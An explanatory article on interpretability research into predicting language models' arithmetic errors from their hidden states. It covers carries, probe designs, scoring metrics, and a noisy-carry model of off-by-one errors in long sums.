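# Internal signals that predict a language model's own arithmetic errors

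## How a model writes a sum and what a probe reads

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes when they add or multiply long numbers without a calculator. A model's internal state often differs between sums it will get right and sums it will get wrong, and researchers can train a small classifier to detect the difference before the model writes a wrong digit. This work belongs to interpretability, which studies what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because every problem has a correct answer that a few lines of code can check, and researchers can generate as many problems as they need.

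If the signal is good enough, a model or the software around it could redo a doubtful step or hand the problem to a calculator. Whether it is good enough depends a lot on what a study measured, at which point in the computation, and how it scored the error predictions.

### From tokens to digits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens, so *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compared three open models. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B use one token per digit and need three steps to write 402. Llama-3-8B usually puts three digits in one token and writes 402 in one step. Single-digit tokens make errors easier to study because the model writes each digit in a separate step.

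The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens or the result of more computation on the vector itself. The hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Researchers also call it the residual-stream activation, because it is a running total of what the layers have added so far. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) trained to do column arithmetic, has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers each.

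The next token comes from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. The model rescales that vector and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score (a "logit"), and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

where h is the hidden state. The software picks a token by these probabilities, often simply the likeliest one, appends it to the text, and the whole process runs again for the next token.

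Researchers can also apply the formula to the hidden state of a middle layer to see which token would rank first if the computation stopped there. Mohsenvand did this on the trained model, which adds a single column per step. The median depth at which the correct output ranked first and stayed there was 19 layers out of 24. Up to layer 15, it ranked first in at most 13% of cases. An arithmetic answer can therefore form late, which is why studies report probe results layer by layer.

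### Columns, carries and writing from the left

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example 123 + 392 + 136. The column sum is the sum of the operands' digits in one decimal place, before any carry. The carry is the whole number passed into a column from the columns to its right.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1, 3, 1 | 2, 9, 3 | 3, 2, 6 |
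| Column sum | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Digit of the answer | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If the digits in a column sum to t and the incoming carry is c, the answer's digit in that column is (t + c) mod 10, and the carry into the next column to the left is (t + c) / 10, rounded down. The carry is 0 or 1 with two operands and can also be 2 with three. Some studies use a finer quantity, the carry potential, which is the sum of the parts of the operands to the right of a column, divided by that column's place value. Its whole-number part is the carry into that column.

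People adding on paper start from the units, so they know each carry by the time they need it. A language model normally writes the answer in reading order, so here it writes the 6 of 651 first. That 6 depends on a carry out of the tens, which can in turn depend on the units, and the model has written neither column yet. If it answers directly, it has to determine the carry in the hidden states that lead up to the first digit. Missing the carry gives 551, and adding an extra 1 gives 751. Both are off-by-one errors, in which the written digit is one below or one above the true digit.

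A digit may depend on a carry that starts more than one column to its right. In 147 + 255, an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the tens digits add up to 9, which produces no carry by itself. But the units add up to 12, and their carry raises the tens to 10, which raises the hundreds from 3 to 4. Someone who looked only at the hundreds and tens columns could not tell whether to write 3 or 4. Three-digit tokens don't remove this difficulty for long numbers, because a ten-digit answer still takes several tokens and the model still writes the leftmost one first.

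### How far such errors persist in 2026

With room to write out their working, the best models now make very few mistakes. On 31 October 2026 Mohsenvand gave ten language models the same 220 problems, 20 at each length: additions with between 10 and 1,000 digits per number, and multiplications with between 2 and 20. The models could spend up to 32,768 tokens on a reply, reasoning included, and the set-up lists no calculator or code tool. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right, and every sum of up to 100 digits. What remains is awkward for a user, because GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were finished replies that looked just like its correct ones. (Most of Gemini's errors were easier to spot: 9 of 13 replies ran out of tokens.) Each model had one attempt per problem, so gaps of a few problems mean little. Smaller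 models did much worse, as a selection of the results shows, in correct answers out of 20:

| Model | 10-digit sums | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
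| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no written reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Those scores depend heavily on chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Without it, models reach their limit on much smaller problems. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models score above 90% on three-digit multiplication when they answer directly, but that even frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication this way. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked models for "just the answer" to sums of two numbers, with 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer.

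Deployed systems often run code or call a calculator to avoid arithmetic errors. This helps a great deal, but Bie and colleagues still saw errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. The model sometimes skipped the tool or miscopied its result.

Most research on internal signals studies small open models that answer directly. Reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, which the makers of the strongest models don't publish, and small models make plenty of errors to study. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five such models on 16,991 multiplications, none larger than three digits by four, and the models got between 25% and 61% right. Findings from small models like these may not hold for a frontier system that writes out its working.

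### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to read one quantity from a model's hidden state at a chosen position and layer, while the model stays unchanged. The training label can be the true digit, the digit the model goes on to write, the carry, or a mark of "right" or "wrong". A probe trained on that mark is called a correctness probe.

The simplest kind of probe has one list of weights for each possible label. It multiplies the hidden state by each list, adds up the products for each label, and outputs the label with the highest total. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan also tried a small neural network with 512 internal units in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). Training adjusts only the probe's weights and usually uses a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

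A hidden state contains so many numbers that a probe can memorise its training examples, so researchers score it on examples held out from training. Sun and colleagues split 800 sums into 560 for training and 240 for testing. With so few test sums, a probe that scores 90% could easily have a true accuracy two percentage points higher or lower.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the label it is trained to predict. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) trained probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on another 200. In Llama 3 8B, probes for the separate digits recovered the whole number about 91% of the time, while a probe of the same type trained to predict the number's value directly succeeded less than 1% of the time. A probe may therefore fail only because its label puts the information in the wrong form.

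### Keeping score

Errors on short sums are rare, so a detector's raw accuracy is misleading. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 319,972 three-digit sums, and it got 3,329 of them wrong, about 1%. A detector that labelled every answer as right would be 99% accurate but would never find an error. Researchers therefore build balanced test sets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, on which guessing scores 50%. Sun and colleagues also balanced the digits in the answers, which makes it harder for a probe to score well just by learning that some digits go wrong more often than others. However, a balanced score doesn't show how well a probe would work in everyday use, where errors are rare and false alarms can outnumber correct alarms.

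Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the chosen cut-off. A correctness probe usually gives each answer a score, say between 0 and 1, and an answer is classified as right if its score is above the cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

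It's hard to compare an accuracy from one paper with an AUROC from another. Suppose a probe scores two right answers at 0.95 and 0.90, and two wrong answers at 0.80 and 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all four as right and is 50% accurate. Its AUROC is 1, because both right answers score above both wrong ones, and a cut-off of 0.85 would separate them. AUROC also doesn't change just because errors become rarer, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

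### Forecasting, detecting and acting

The common claim that a model "knows" it has made an arithmetic error can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A forecast uses a hidden state computed before the answer exists. Sun and colleagues read the state at the equals sign, before the model has written any digit of the result. Wen and colleagues read it at every digit, mainly in the last layer. This still forecasts the next digit, but very late, because only the final formula separates that hidden state from the token. The earlier digits are also already in the text, and one of them may be wrong.

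Detection uses hidden states from after the model has written its answer. These states can contain information about the written digits as well as the question, so a probe could in principle pick up a mismatch between the two. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the error beforehand.

A model acts on the signal when the signal changes the model's own output, for example by making it stop and redo a step without a prompt. In the correction trial of Sun and colleagues, a probe flagged a step, and the researchers' software then inserted a one-sentence warning that the step looked suspicious. The model redid the step, but in response to this outside prompt.

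### Readable does not mean used

A probe can succeed even if the model makes no use of what the probe reads. It might find the operands in the hidden state and do the addition itself. To check for this, Sun and colleagues compared layers. At layer 5 of 26, their probes could already read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the true answer only did well in much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the addition, layer 5 should have been enough. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that they weren't, since deeper layers may hold the operands in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues make the modest claim that the probes clean up a partial, noisy version of the result that is already in the hidden state.

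To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and altered the number's hidden state at layer 3, along the directions their probe reads, to shift one digit by five. Changing the 7 in 375 to a 2, for example, should make the model write 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time and came close in about half the cases. Inserting a random number instead would produce the target 0.1% of the time, so the model does use this information to some extent. But its success rate was far below the 91% that the probes achieved at reading. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or that some of the information had moved elsewhere before layer 3.

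Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B with steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state to change what the model writes. Pushing the state towards a higher carry raised the written digit by one, and states near the border between two digits needed a smaller push. This links the carry information to the written digit. It doesn't establish a separate internal marker for "this digit is wrong", and their probe results suggest there is no sharp one. On balanced data, a probe read the digit the model was about to write with 98.81% accuracy, while the correctness probe reached 82.41%.

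## Reading errors from the hidden state in three-digit sums

Errors in short sums are easier to predict than errors in long ones. Wen and colleagues' 82% score came from ten-digit numbers. Sun and colleagues studied sums of two three-digit numbers, and their best probes predicted whether the answer would be right with about 95% accuracy on balanced data. These probes use only the hidden state from which the model produces the first digit of its answer. Other probes can usually recover both the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit from the same state.

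A probe's ability to recover the correct digit is surprising because it suggests that a model can compute the right answer and still write a wrong one. But the probe might get the digit by finishing the sum itself, so the result doesn't prove that the model had computed the answer.

### The sums and the errors

Sun and colleagues used Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Their prompt showed two solved examples and asked for each answer as an equation, such as 327+471=798, so the model wrote both numbers and an equals sign before the result. Because Gemma writes one digit per token, it uses the hidden state at the equals sign to produce the hundreds digit.

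All the sums came to less than 1,000, which keeps every correct answer at three digits. There are 320,400 such sums if 327+471 and 471+327 count separately, and the researchers ran the model on nearly all of them. The errors in its 3,329 wrong answers fell very unevenly across the digits:

| Digit of the answer | Wrong answers in which this digit was wrong | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
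| Hundreds | 3,328 | almost 100% |
| Tens | 2,203 | 66% |
| Units | 537 | 16% |

Only one wrong answer had the correct hundreds digit, so a probe that predicts errors in that digit can stand in for one that predicts errors anywhere in the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore made the hundreds digit their target.

About two thirds of these wrong answers also had a wrong tens digit, so most of the errors involved more than a missed carry into the hundreds, which would leave the tens and units correct. This may be because Gemma writes the hundreds digit first, so a mistake there is already in the text when it writes the tens. Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and its errors were more isolated. When Levy and Geva asked it to add between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit. The tasks differ too much to show that tokenization explains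 the difference.

Sun and colleagues built their balanced set of 800 sums by sorting sums into eight groups according to the hundreds digit the model wrote, then drawing 100 from each group, mixing right and wrong answers. The digits ran from 2 to 9 because two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200. Guessing the digit at random would therefore succeed about 12.5% of the time.

### Four ways to read a digit

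The researchers trained four kinds of probe separately at each of the model's 26 layers. In the formulas below, h is the hidden state, ŷ is the probe's prediction, and the other letters stand for numbers that training adjusts.

The linear probe computes one weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest whole number:

ŷ = w · h + b

This assumes that the hidden state moves in one direction, by equal steps, as the digit increases.

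The logistic probe, short for multi-class logistic regression, has one list of weights wᵢ for each digit i:

ŷ = the i for which wᵢ · h is largest

A linear classifier doesn't need the hidden state to represent the digits in numerical order. The representation of a 7 can lie anywhere relative to that of a 6, as long as a weighted sum of the activations separates it from those of the other digits.

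The MLP probe (multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network. It computes 512 weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results into one score per digit:

ŷ = the i with the largest score in W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂

The ReLU step replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the MLP learn relationships that a plain weighted sum can't express, including some arithmetic.

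The circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point on a flat surface, and measures the direction of that point from the centre:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

ŷ = 10θ / 2π

The function atan2 turns the two coordinates into an angle θ, and the second line converts θ into one of ten digits, each covering 36 degrees. This probe uses only two lists of weights, compared with ten for the logistic probe and 512 in the first layer of the MLP.

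### Why an angle suits a digit

The circular probe for digits comes from Levy and Geva, who adapted it from work on days of the week and months of the year. They gave each digit t a target point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

and chose the weights that brought the hidden states as close as possible to their targets. They also tried other number bases, with a different number of points on the circle. Base 10 recovered over 90% of numbers in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while most other bases stayed below about 20%.

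A circle fits column arithmetic well because digits wrap around, so that adding 1 to 9 gives 0 and a carry. The circle places 0 next to 9 instead of at the opposite end, as a ruler would, and adding any digit is a rotation. Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately also protects against noise. A 1% error could turn 120 into 121 if the model stored it as a single quantity, but it would be too small to change any digit stored separately.

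The circle also explains why a plain linear probe fails. A linear probe measures how far the hidden state lies along one straight direction. That distance rises and then falls as the digits go round the circle, so some pairs of digits get the same reading. If the digits 2 to 9 lay exactly on Levy and Geva's circle, the best straight-line fit would predict 7.8 for both 7 and 9, and 3.2 for both 2 and 4. After rounding, it would get only 3, 5, 6 and 8 right. In the experiment, the linear probe's accuracy stayed low at every layer.

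The name "linear probe" is a little misleading here, because the logistic probe also uses only weighted sums, and it did about as well as the circular one. Weighted sums can therefore separate the digits, but placing them all on a single numerical scale fails.

The logistic probe's success also weakens the case for a true circle, since the probe would work on ten separate clusters in almost any arrangement. Sun and colleagues examined the arrangement directly with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most. The digits were mixed together at layer 15 and formed clusters in a roughly circular layout at layer 25. But the sample contained no hundreds digit of 0 or 1, so it can't show whether the ring closes between 9 and 0 or the digits lie along a curve whose ends don't meet.

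Other evidence that models arrange digits in a circle is mixed. Wen and colleagues, whose sums used all ten digits, found 0 and 9 far apart in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, whereas a simple circle would put them next to each other. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves, which are closely related to circles, read numbers accurately from most layers of six models in three families. Both findings could be right, because a model may store numbers one way while it works with them and rearrange them just before it picks a token. The logistic and MLP probes don't assume a circle, so error prediction doesn't depend on whether the model uses one.

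### How the scores change with depth

For every probe except the linear one, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off near the end of the network, whether the probe was predicting the digit that Gemma was about to write or the true digit. The circular, logistic and MLP probes reached about 92% accuracy on Gemma's next digit in the last four or five layers, and passed 90% on the true digit.

The 92% score reflects the probes more than the model. Gemma chooses its digit using weighted sums of the last hidden state, just as a logistic probe does, so some set of weights must recover the model's digit every time, but the probes didn't find it from 560 training sums. Some of their misses on the true digit may have the same cause, so these scores are better seen as lower limits on what the hidden state contains.

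The score for the true digit is more informative because the model got about half of the sums wrong, so a probe that copied the model's digit would score around 50%. Even if a probe that scored 90% made all its errors on sums the model got wrong, it would still have found the true digit in about four out of five of those sums.

### Five ways to predict an error

Sun and colleagues then used the same hidden states to predict whether the model's hundreds digit would be right. They built five detectors:

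| Detector | Training | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two circular probes | One learns the model's digit, the other the true digit | "Wrong" if the two predictions differ |
| Two logistic probes | As above | As above |
| Two MLP probes | As above | As above |
| Joint circular probe | Two angles learn together from "right" and "wrong" labels | Depends on the difference between the angles |
| Single MLP | Learns directly from "right" and "wrong" labels | Whichever label gets the higher score |

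The detectors with two separate probes are the easiest to interpret. Take 263 + 388, which is 651. The hundreds digits add up to 5 and a carry raises this to 6. If the model is about to write 5, the probe for the model's digit should return 5 and the probe for the true digit should return 6. The mismatch predicts an error:

answer right ⇔ predicted model digit = predicted true digit

This method doesn't require training a detector on "right" and "wrong" labels, because the two digit probes are enough to detect errors. It also suggests a replacement digit when it flags an error.

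This method can fail when either probe misreads the state. Suppose that each probe is right 92% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would then agree on only about 85% of the model's right answers, and the other 15% would be falsely flagged as errors. Wrong answers would be misclassified much less often, because a misreading usually still leaves two different digits. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, overall accuracy would be roughly 91%.

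The single MLP avoids the problem by learning directly whether the model's answer is correct. When Sun and colleagues later tried to get the model to redo its mistakes, they chose this MLP, at layer 25, as their best detector.

The joint circular probe is harder to interpret than its name suggests. Its formula is

ŷ = σ(θ₁ − θ₂)

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal angles give 0.5, which is exactly undecided, and differences in opposite directions push towards opposite verdicts. So this detector can't work by checking whether two digits match. Its angles don't have to represent the model's digit and the true digit at all, and it makes more sense to treat it as a correctness probe that happens to use two angles.

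All five detectors were close to chance in the early layers, and most passed 90% in the later ones. The best detector scored 95.4% with two solved examples in the prompt, 95.8% with one and 94.6% with none, so the result doesn't depend on the exact prompt. The low scores in early layers suggest that the detectors weren't relying on a simple feature of the question, such as large digits. Other probes can already recover the operands near the start of the network, so the detectors should have picked up such a feature there.

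Errors are rare in ordinary use, so most of a detector's alarms would be false. Out of 10,000 ordinary sums, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch about 99 of the 104 errors but also flag about 495 correct answers. The warning also comes late, because the best layers for detection are among the last, when the model has almost finished computing its digit.

### Subtraction, longer numbers and a second model

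Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in three other settings. In one, they trained the probes on a mix of 800 additions and 800 subtractions. The probes did about as well as on addition alone. The researchers did not test multiplication or division.

The test on longer numbers used 900 examples, with operands from 100 to 99,999 and a balanced spread of first digits. The probes again did well at predicting the model's digit, the true digit and whether the model was correct. However, the target was still only the first digit of the answer. Almost every error in a three-digit sum is in that digit, but a five-digit answer has more digits that can be wrong, and predicting the first one well doesn't show whether the others are correct.

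The third setting was Microsoft's Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that differs from Gemma in architecture, training data and tokenizer. The digit probes and the error detectors both exceeded 90% accuracy in its deeper layers. The signal is therefore unlikely to be specific to Gemma, though the evidence comes from only two small models. Probes trained on isolated sums also kept much of their accuracy on word problems.

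### Does the probe do the addition itself?

The hidden state also contains the operands, so the probe for the true digit may have learned to add them. In that case, its success would not show that the model itself had computed the true digit.

This is an old worry about probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addressed it for language, with probes that label parts of speech or grammatical links. The remedy was a control task, in which the researchers replace the real labels with random ones. The model can't have learned the random labels, so any success comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the resulting measure as

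selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that the information comes from the model. In the original study, linear probes were more selective than MLPs when both identified parts of speech with similar accuracy. The logistic probe matched the MLP on Gemma's sums, which is reassuring by that standard.

Sun and colleagues relied instead on their comparison of layers. At layer 5, their MLP probes read the operands with these accuracies:

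| Digit | First operand | Second operand |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tens | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Units | 95.0% | 100.0% |

The probes for the true answer did well only much deeper in the network, so Sun and colleagues conclude that those probes aren't simply computing the sum.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that reading the operands is most of the task. If the misreadings in the table are independent, all six operand digits are read correctly at layer 5 in only about 78% of sums, so even a perfect adder would make mistakes. The probe would also have to learn addition, including the carry, from 560 examples.

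How hard this is depends on the form in which the model stores the operands. If the hidden state holds each number as a quantity along a straight line, adding two of them is a weighted sum, which even a logistic probe can compute. If it holds digits as angles α and β, the probe needs the angle α + β, and

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

This formula multiplies coordinates together, which a weighted sum can't do and an MLP can only learn to approximate. Probes might therefore fail at layer 5 simply because the operands are in a form that is hard for them to use.

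Still, a change between layer 5 and the late layers makes the true digit easy to recover with a very simple probe. This is evidence that the model does some of the computation, but it doesn't show that the model finishes it, which is why Sun and colleagues say only that the probes "refine partial, noisy information about the result".

### One step short of the answer

The comparison of layers can't rule out that the probe does the last step of the addition itself, using partial information in the hidden state. To write the hundreds digit of 263 + 388, a model needs the column sum, 5, and the carry, 1. Suppose a late hidden state contains both, but the model never properly combines them and writes 5. A probe trained on the correct digits could learn to add the carry to the column sum and return 6, even though the model never computed 6. Adding a carry of 0 or 1 to one digit is far easier to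 learn than adding two three-digit numbers.

Late layers do contain the column sum and the carry. When Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers, simple probes on the last layer read the final digit of the column sum with 98.60% accuracy, the carry with 96.84%, and the true digit with 94.85%. If the first two probes' errors were independent, adding their outputs would give the right digit about 95.5% of the time, almost the same as the score for the true digit. The comparison is rough, because Wen and colleagues balanced the data separately for each probe, but it shows that a probe for the true digit could reach its score by combining the column sum and the carry, even if the layer didn't contain the finished answer.

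The hidden state also tends to contain the information needed for the correct answer even when the model's answer is wrong. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a larger probe recovered the exact column sum, a number from 0 to 27, in 89.35% of cases.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of an unfinished sum inside a model that writes out its steps. The researchers converted the hidden state at layer 23, just before the result of 6 + 8 + 1, into token probabilities. The base model gave 36.8% to 14, which leaves out the carry, and only 7.5% to the correct 15. Three further-trained versions also ranked 14 above 15. This is only one sum, but a probe trained on true digits could have learned to correct this kind of state.

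Wen and colleagues found no clear layer at which probes could read the column sum and the carry but not yet the true digit. Such a layer would help researchers separate a finished answer from the quantities used to compute it. In Qwen3-4B, probe accuracy for the column sum, the true digit and the model's own digit stayed close to chance until layer 24 of 36, then rose together. Accuracy for the carry was less steady in the middle layers but peaked with the others.

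Which account is right makes little difference for predicting errors, since the mismatch is there either way, but it matters for repairing them. A better way of choosing the token might be enough if the hidden state already contains the right digit, but if the model has only the parts, the repair would still have to combine them.

### Answers that a model holds but does not give

Sun and colleagues link their result to a wider finding that models can encode correct answers without producing them. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a correctness probe to choose among them. The chosen answers were more accurate than the model's usual answers on trivia, pronoun and maths questions. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

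*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a question as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from a probe on the model's hidden states or from its output probabilities. Across three models and about 1,700 factual questions, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, with the probe than with output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

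Gekhman and colleagues also warn that recognising a wrong answer isn't the same as knowing the right one, because a probe may only be detecting uncertainty. The warning applies to Sun and colleagues' single MLP, which only classifies answers as right or wrong, but less to their probe for the true digit, which must pick one of eight digits.

The hidden states may not be needed to find this information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small Qwen model 1,200 logic problems asking whether a conclusion followed. The model answered yes every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" already reached 0.89. Moving the cut-off on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a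 probe. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008.

Something similar could be happening in Gemma's sums. If the model scores 5 slightly above 6 and outputs 5, the correct digit may be the one with the second-highest score. A probe trained on data in which half of the answers are wrong could learn to choose that digit whenever the top two scores are close. Orgad and colleagues' results on maths problems suggest that this wouldn't fully explain a probe's performance. Their probe read the hidden state at the answer and reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B, while the lowest output score among the answer's tokens gave 0.89 and 0.71. Sun and colleagues don't report this baseline for their three-digit sums, so it is unclear how much of their 95% depends on access to the hidden states.

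## How errors in long sums depend on the carry

When a language model adds long numbers, most of its wrong digits are off by one, as they would be if it got the carry wrong. Based on this pattern, Wen and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which the network imprecisely estimates the sum of the columns to the right and writes a wrong digit when the estimate falls on the wrong side of a whole number. This predicts which columns are prone to errors, and may explain why a correctness probe does worse on long sums than on three-digit ones.

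### Collecting the errors

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The prompt asked for only a number, and the researchers started the model's reply with the sum and an equals sign. Because Qwen3 uses one token per digit, the next token had to be the first digit of the answer. The software always picked the most likely token, so the model repeats any mistake when it gets the same sum again.

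They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit. One of their samples shows why this is useful:

651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060

The model wrote 1315289000060. The first six digits are correct, but the model wrote 9 instead of 8 in the millions place, and the next three digits are wrong too. Those three digits came after a mistake that was already in the text, so they say little about what caused it. Stopping early means that every hidden state in the data comes from an answer that was correct up to that point. (The numbers in this sample have twelve digits, although the paper describes its main task as ten-digit addition.)

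Most of the analysis uses the last layer's hidden state at the fifth digit of the answer. The researchers chose the sums so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 were equally common at that digit.

### The carry potential

The carry into a column is a whole number, but some carries are much closer calls than others. The carry potential, written Φ, measures how close. If r₁ is the column sum immediately to the right of the current column, r₂ is the next one along, and so on, then

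Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

carry = ⌊Φ⌋

where ⌊Φ⌋ means Φ rounded down. With three addends, Φ is always below 3, so the carry is at most 2.

In the sample above, the digits in the millions column are 7, 9 and 2, which gives a column sum of 18. The columns to its right contribute the following:

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Contribution to Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred thousands | 6, 0, 1 | 7 | 0.7 |
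| Ten thousands | 7, 8, 3 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Thousands | 2, 9, 6 | 17 | 0.017 |
| Hundreds | 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Tens | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 0.00005 |
| Units | 5, 4, 1 | 10 | 0.00001 |

The potential totals 0.89906, so the true carry is 0 and the correct digit is 8, the last digit of 18. But the potential is not far below 1, and a carry of 1 would turn 18 into 19 and give the 9 that the model wrote.

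### A noisy estimate, rounded down

Wen and colleagues call their explanation the noisy quantization model. It assumes that the network's estimate of Φ is off by a random amount ε, and that the network rounds this estimate down to get the carry:

estimated carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋, where ε ~ N(0, s²)

N(0, s²) is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, so a larger s means a less precise estimate. The explanation also assumes that the network gets the column sum right, so errors come only from the carry.

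The chance of an error follows from the position of Φ between two whole numbers. Let d be its fractional part, and let Q(z) be the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The network misses a carry if the noise pushes the estimate below the whole number beneath Φ, which requires ε < −d. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, this has probability Q(d/s). The network adds a false carry if the noise pushes the estimate up to the next whole number, which requires ε ≥ 1 − d and has probability Q((1 − d)/s). Both can't happen at once, so the probabilities add up:

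P(error) = Q(d/s) + Q((1 − d)/s)

The error rate is about 50% when Φ is a whole number. It falls steeply on either side, then flattens out, and is lowest halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues compare the curve to a row of bathtubs.

In the sample, d is 0.899. To miss a carry, the network would need an error of −0.899, which is 18 times the noise level if s is 0.05, so this essentially never happens. A false carry needs an error of only 0.101, about twice the noise level, and has a probability of about 2%. The risk grows quickly with s:

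| Noise s | Chance of a false carry in the sample | Chance of an error when Φ is halfway between whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2% | practically zero |
| 0.07 | 7.5% | practically zero |
| 0.12 | 20% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 4.6% |

At the highest noise level, even the safest columns sometimes go wrong.

### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Wen and colleagues grouped the digits by carry potential and measured how often the model was off by one in each group. Error rates were highest when the carry potential was near a whole number and lowest around values such as 1.5. The best fit had s ≈ 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, meaning that the curve accounted for 80% of the variance in error rate between groups.

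The size of the errors also fits a wrong carry. Of 705 errors at the fifth digit, 657 (93%) were off by one. A carry that is wrong by one can't explain the other 48.

The same pattern appeared in other settings, with different noise levels:

| Model | Task | Fitted noise s |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Three ten-digit numbers | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | Four ten-digit numbers | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Five ten-digit numbers | 0.25 |
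| Qwen3-8B | Three twelve-digit numbers | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Three ten-digit numbers | 0.07 |

The fits for Qwen3-8B and Gemma had an R² of about 0.7. Wen and colleagues suggest that noise rises with the number of addends because the network has to spread its attention over more digits, but they didn't test this.

The formula doesn't work at the ends of a number. In the units column Φ is always 0, so the formula gives a 50% chance of missing a carry, even though no carry can enter that column. Wen and colleagues found that the first and last digits follow different patterns from the rest.

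The fit also predicts where errors occur better than how many there are. If every fractional part of Φ is equally likely, the formula gives an average error rate of 2s/√(2π) per digit, or about 0.8s. With s = 0.05, the model should get about 4% of digits wrong and about two thirds of ten-digit sums entirely right. On a test set of 1,000 such sums, Qwen3-4B got only 28% right. The same estimate is much closer for Qwen3-8B, at about 61% against a measured 56%. Both models have the same fitted noise but very different accuracy, so something besides s must affect accuracy.

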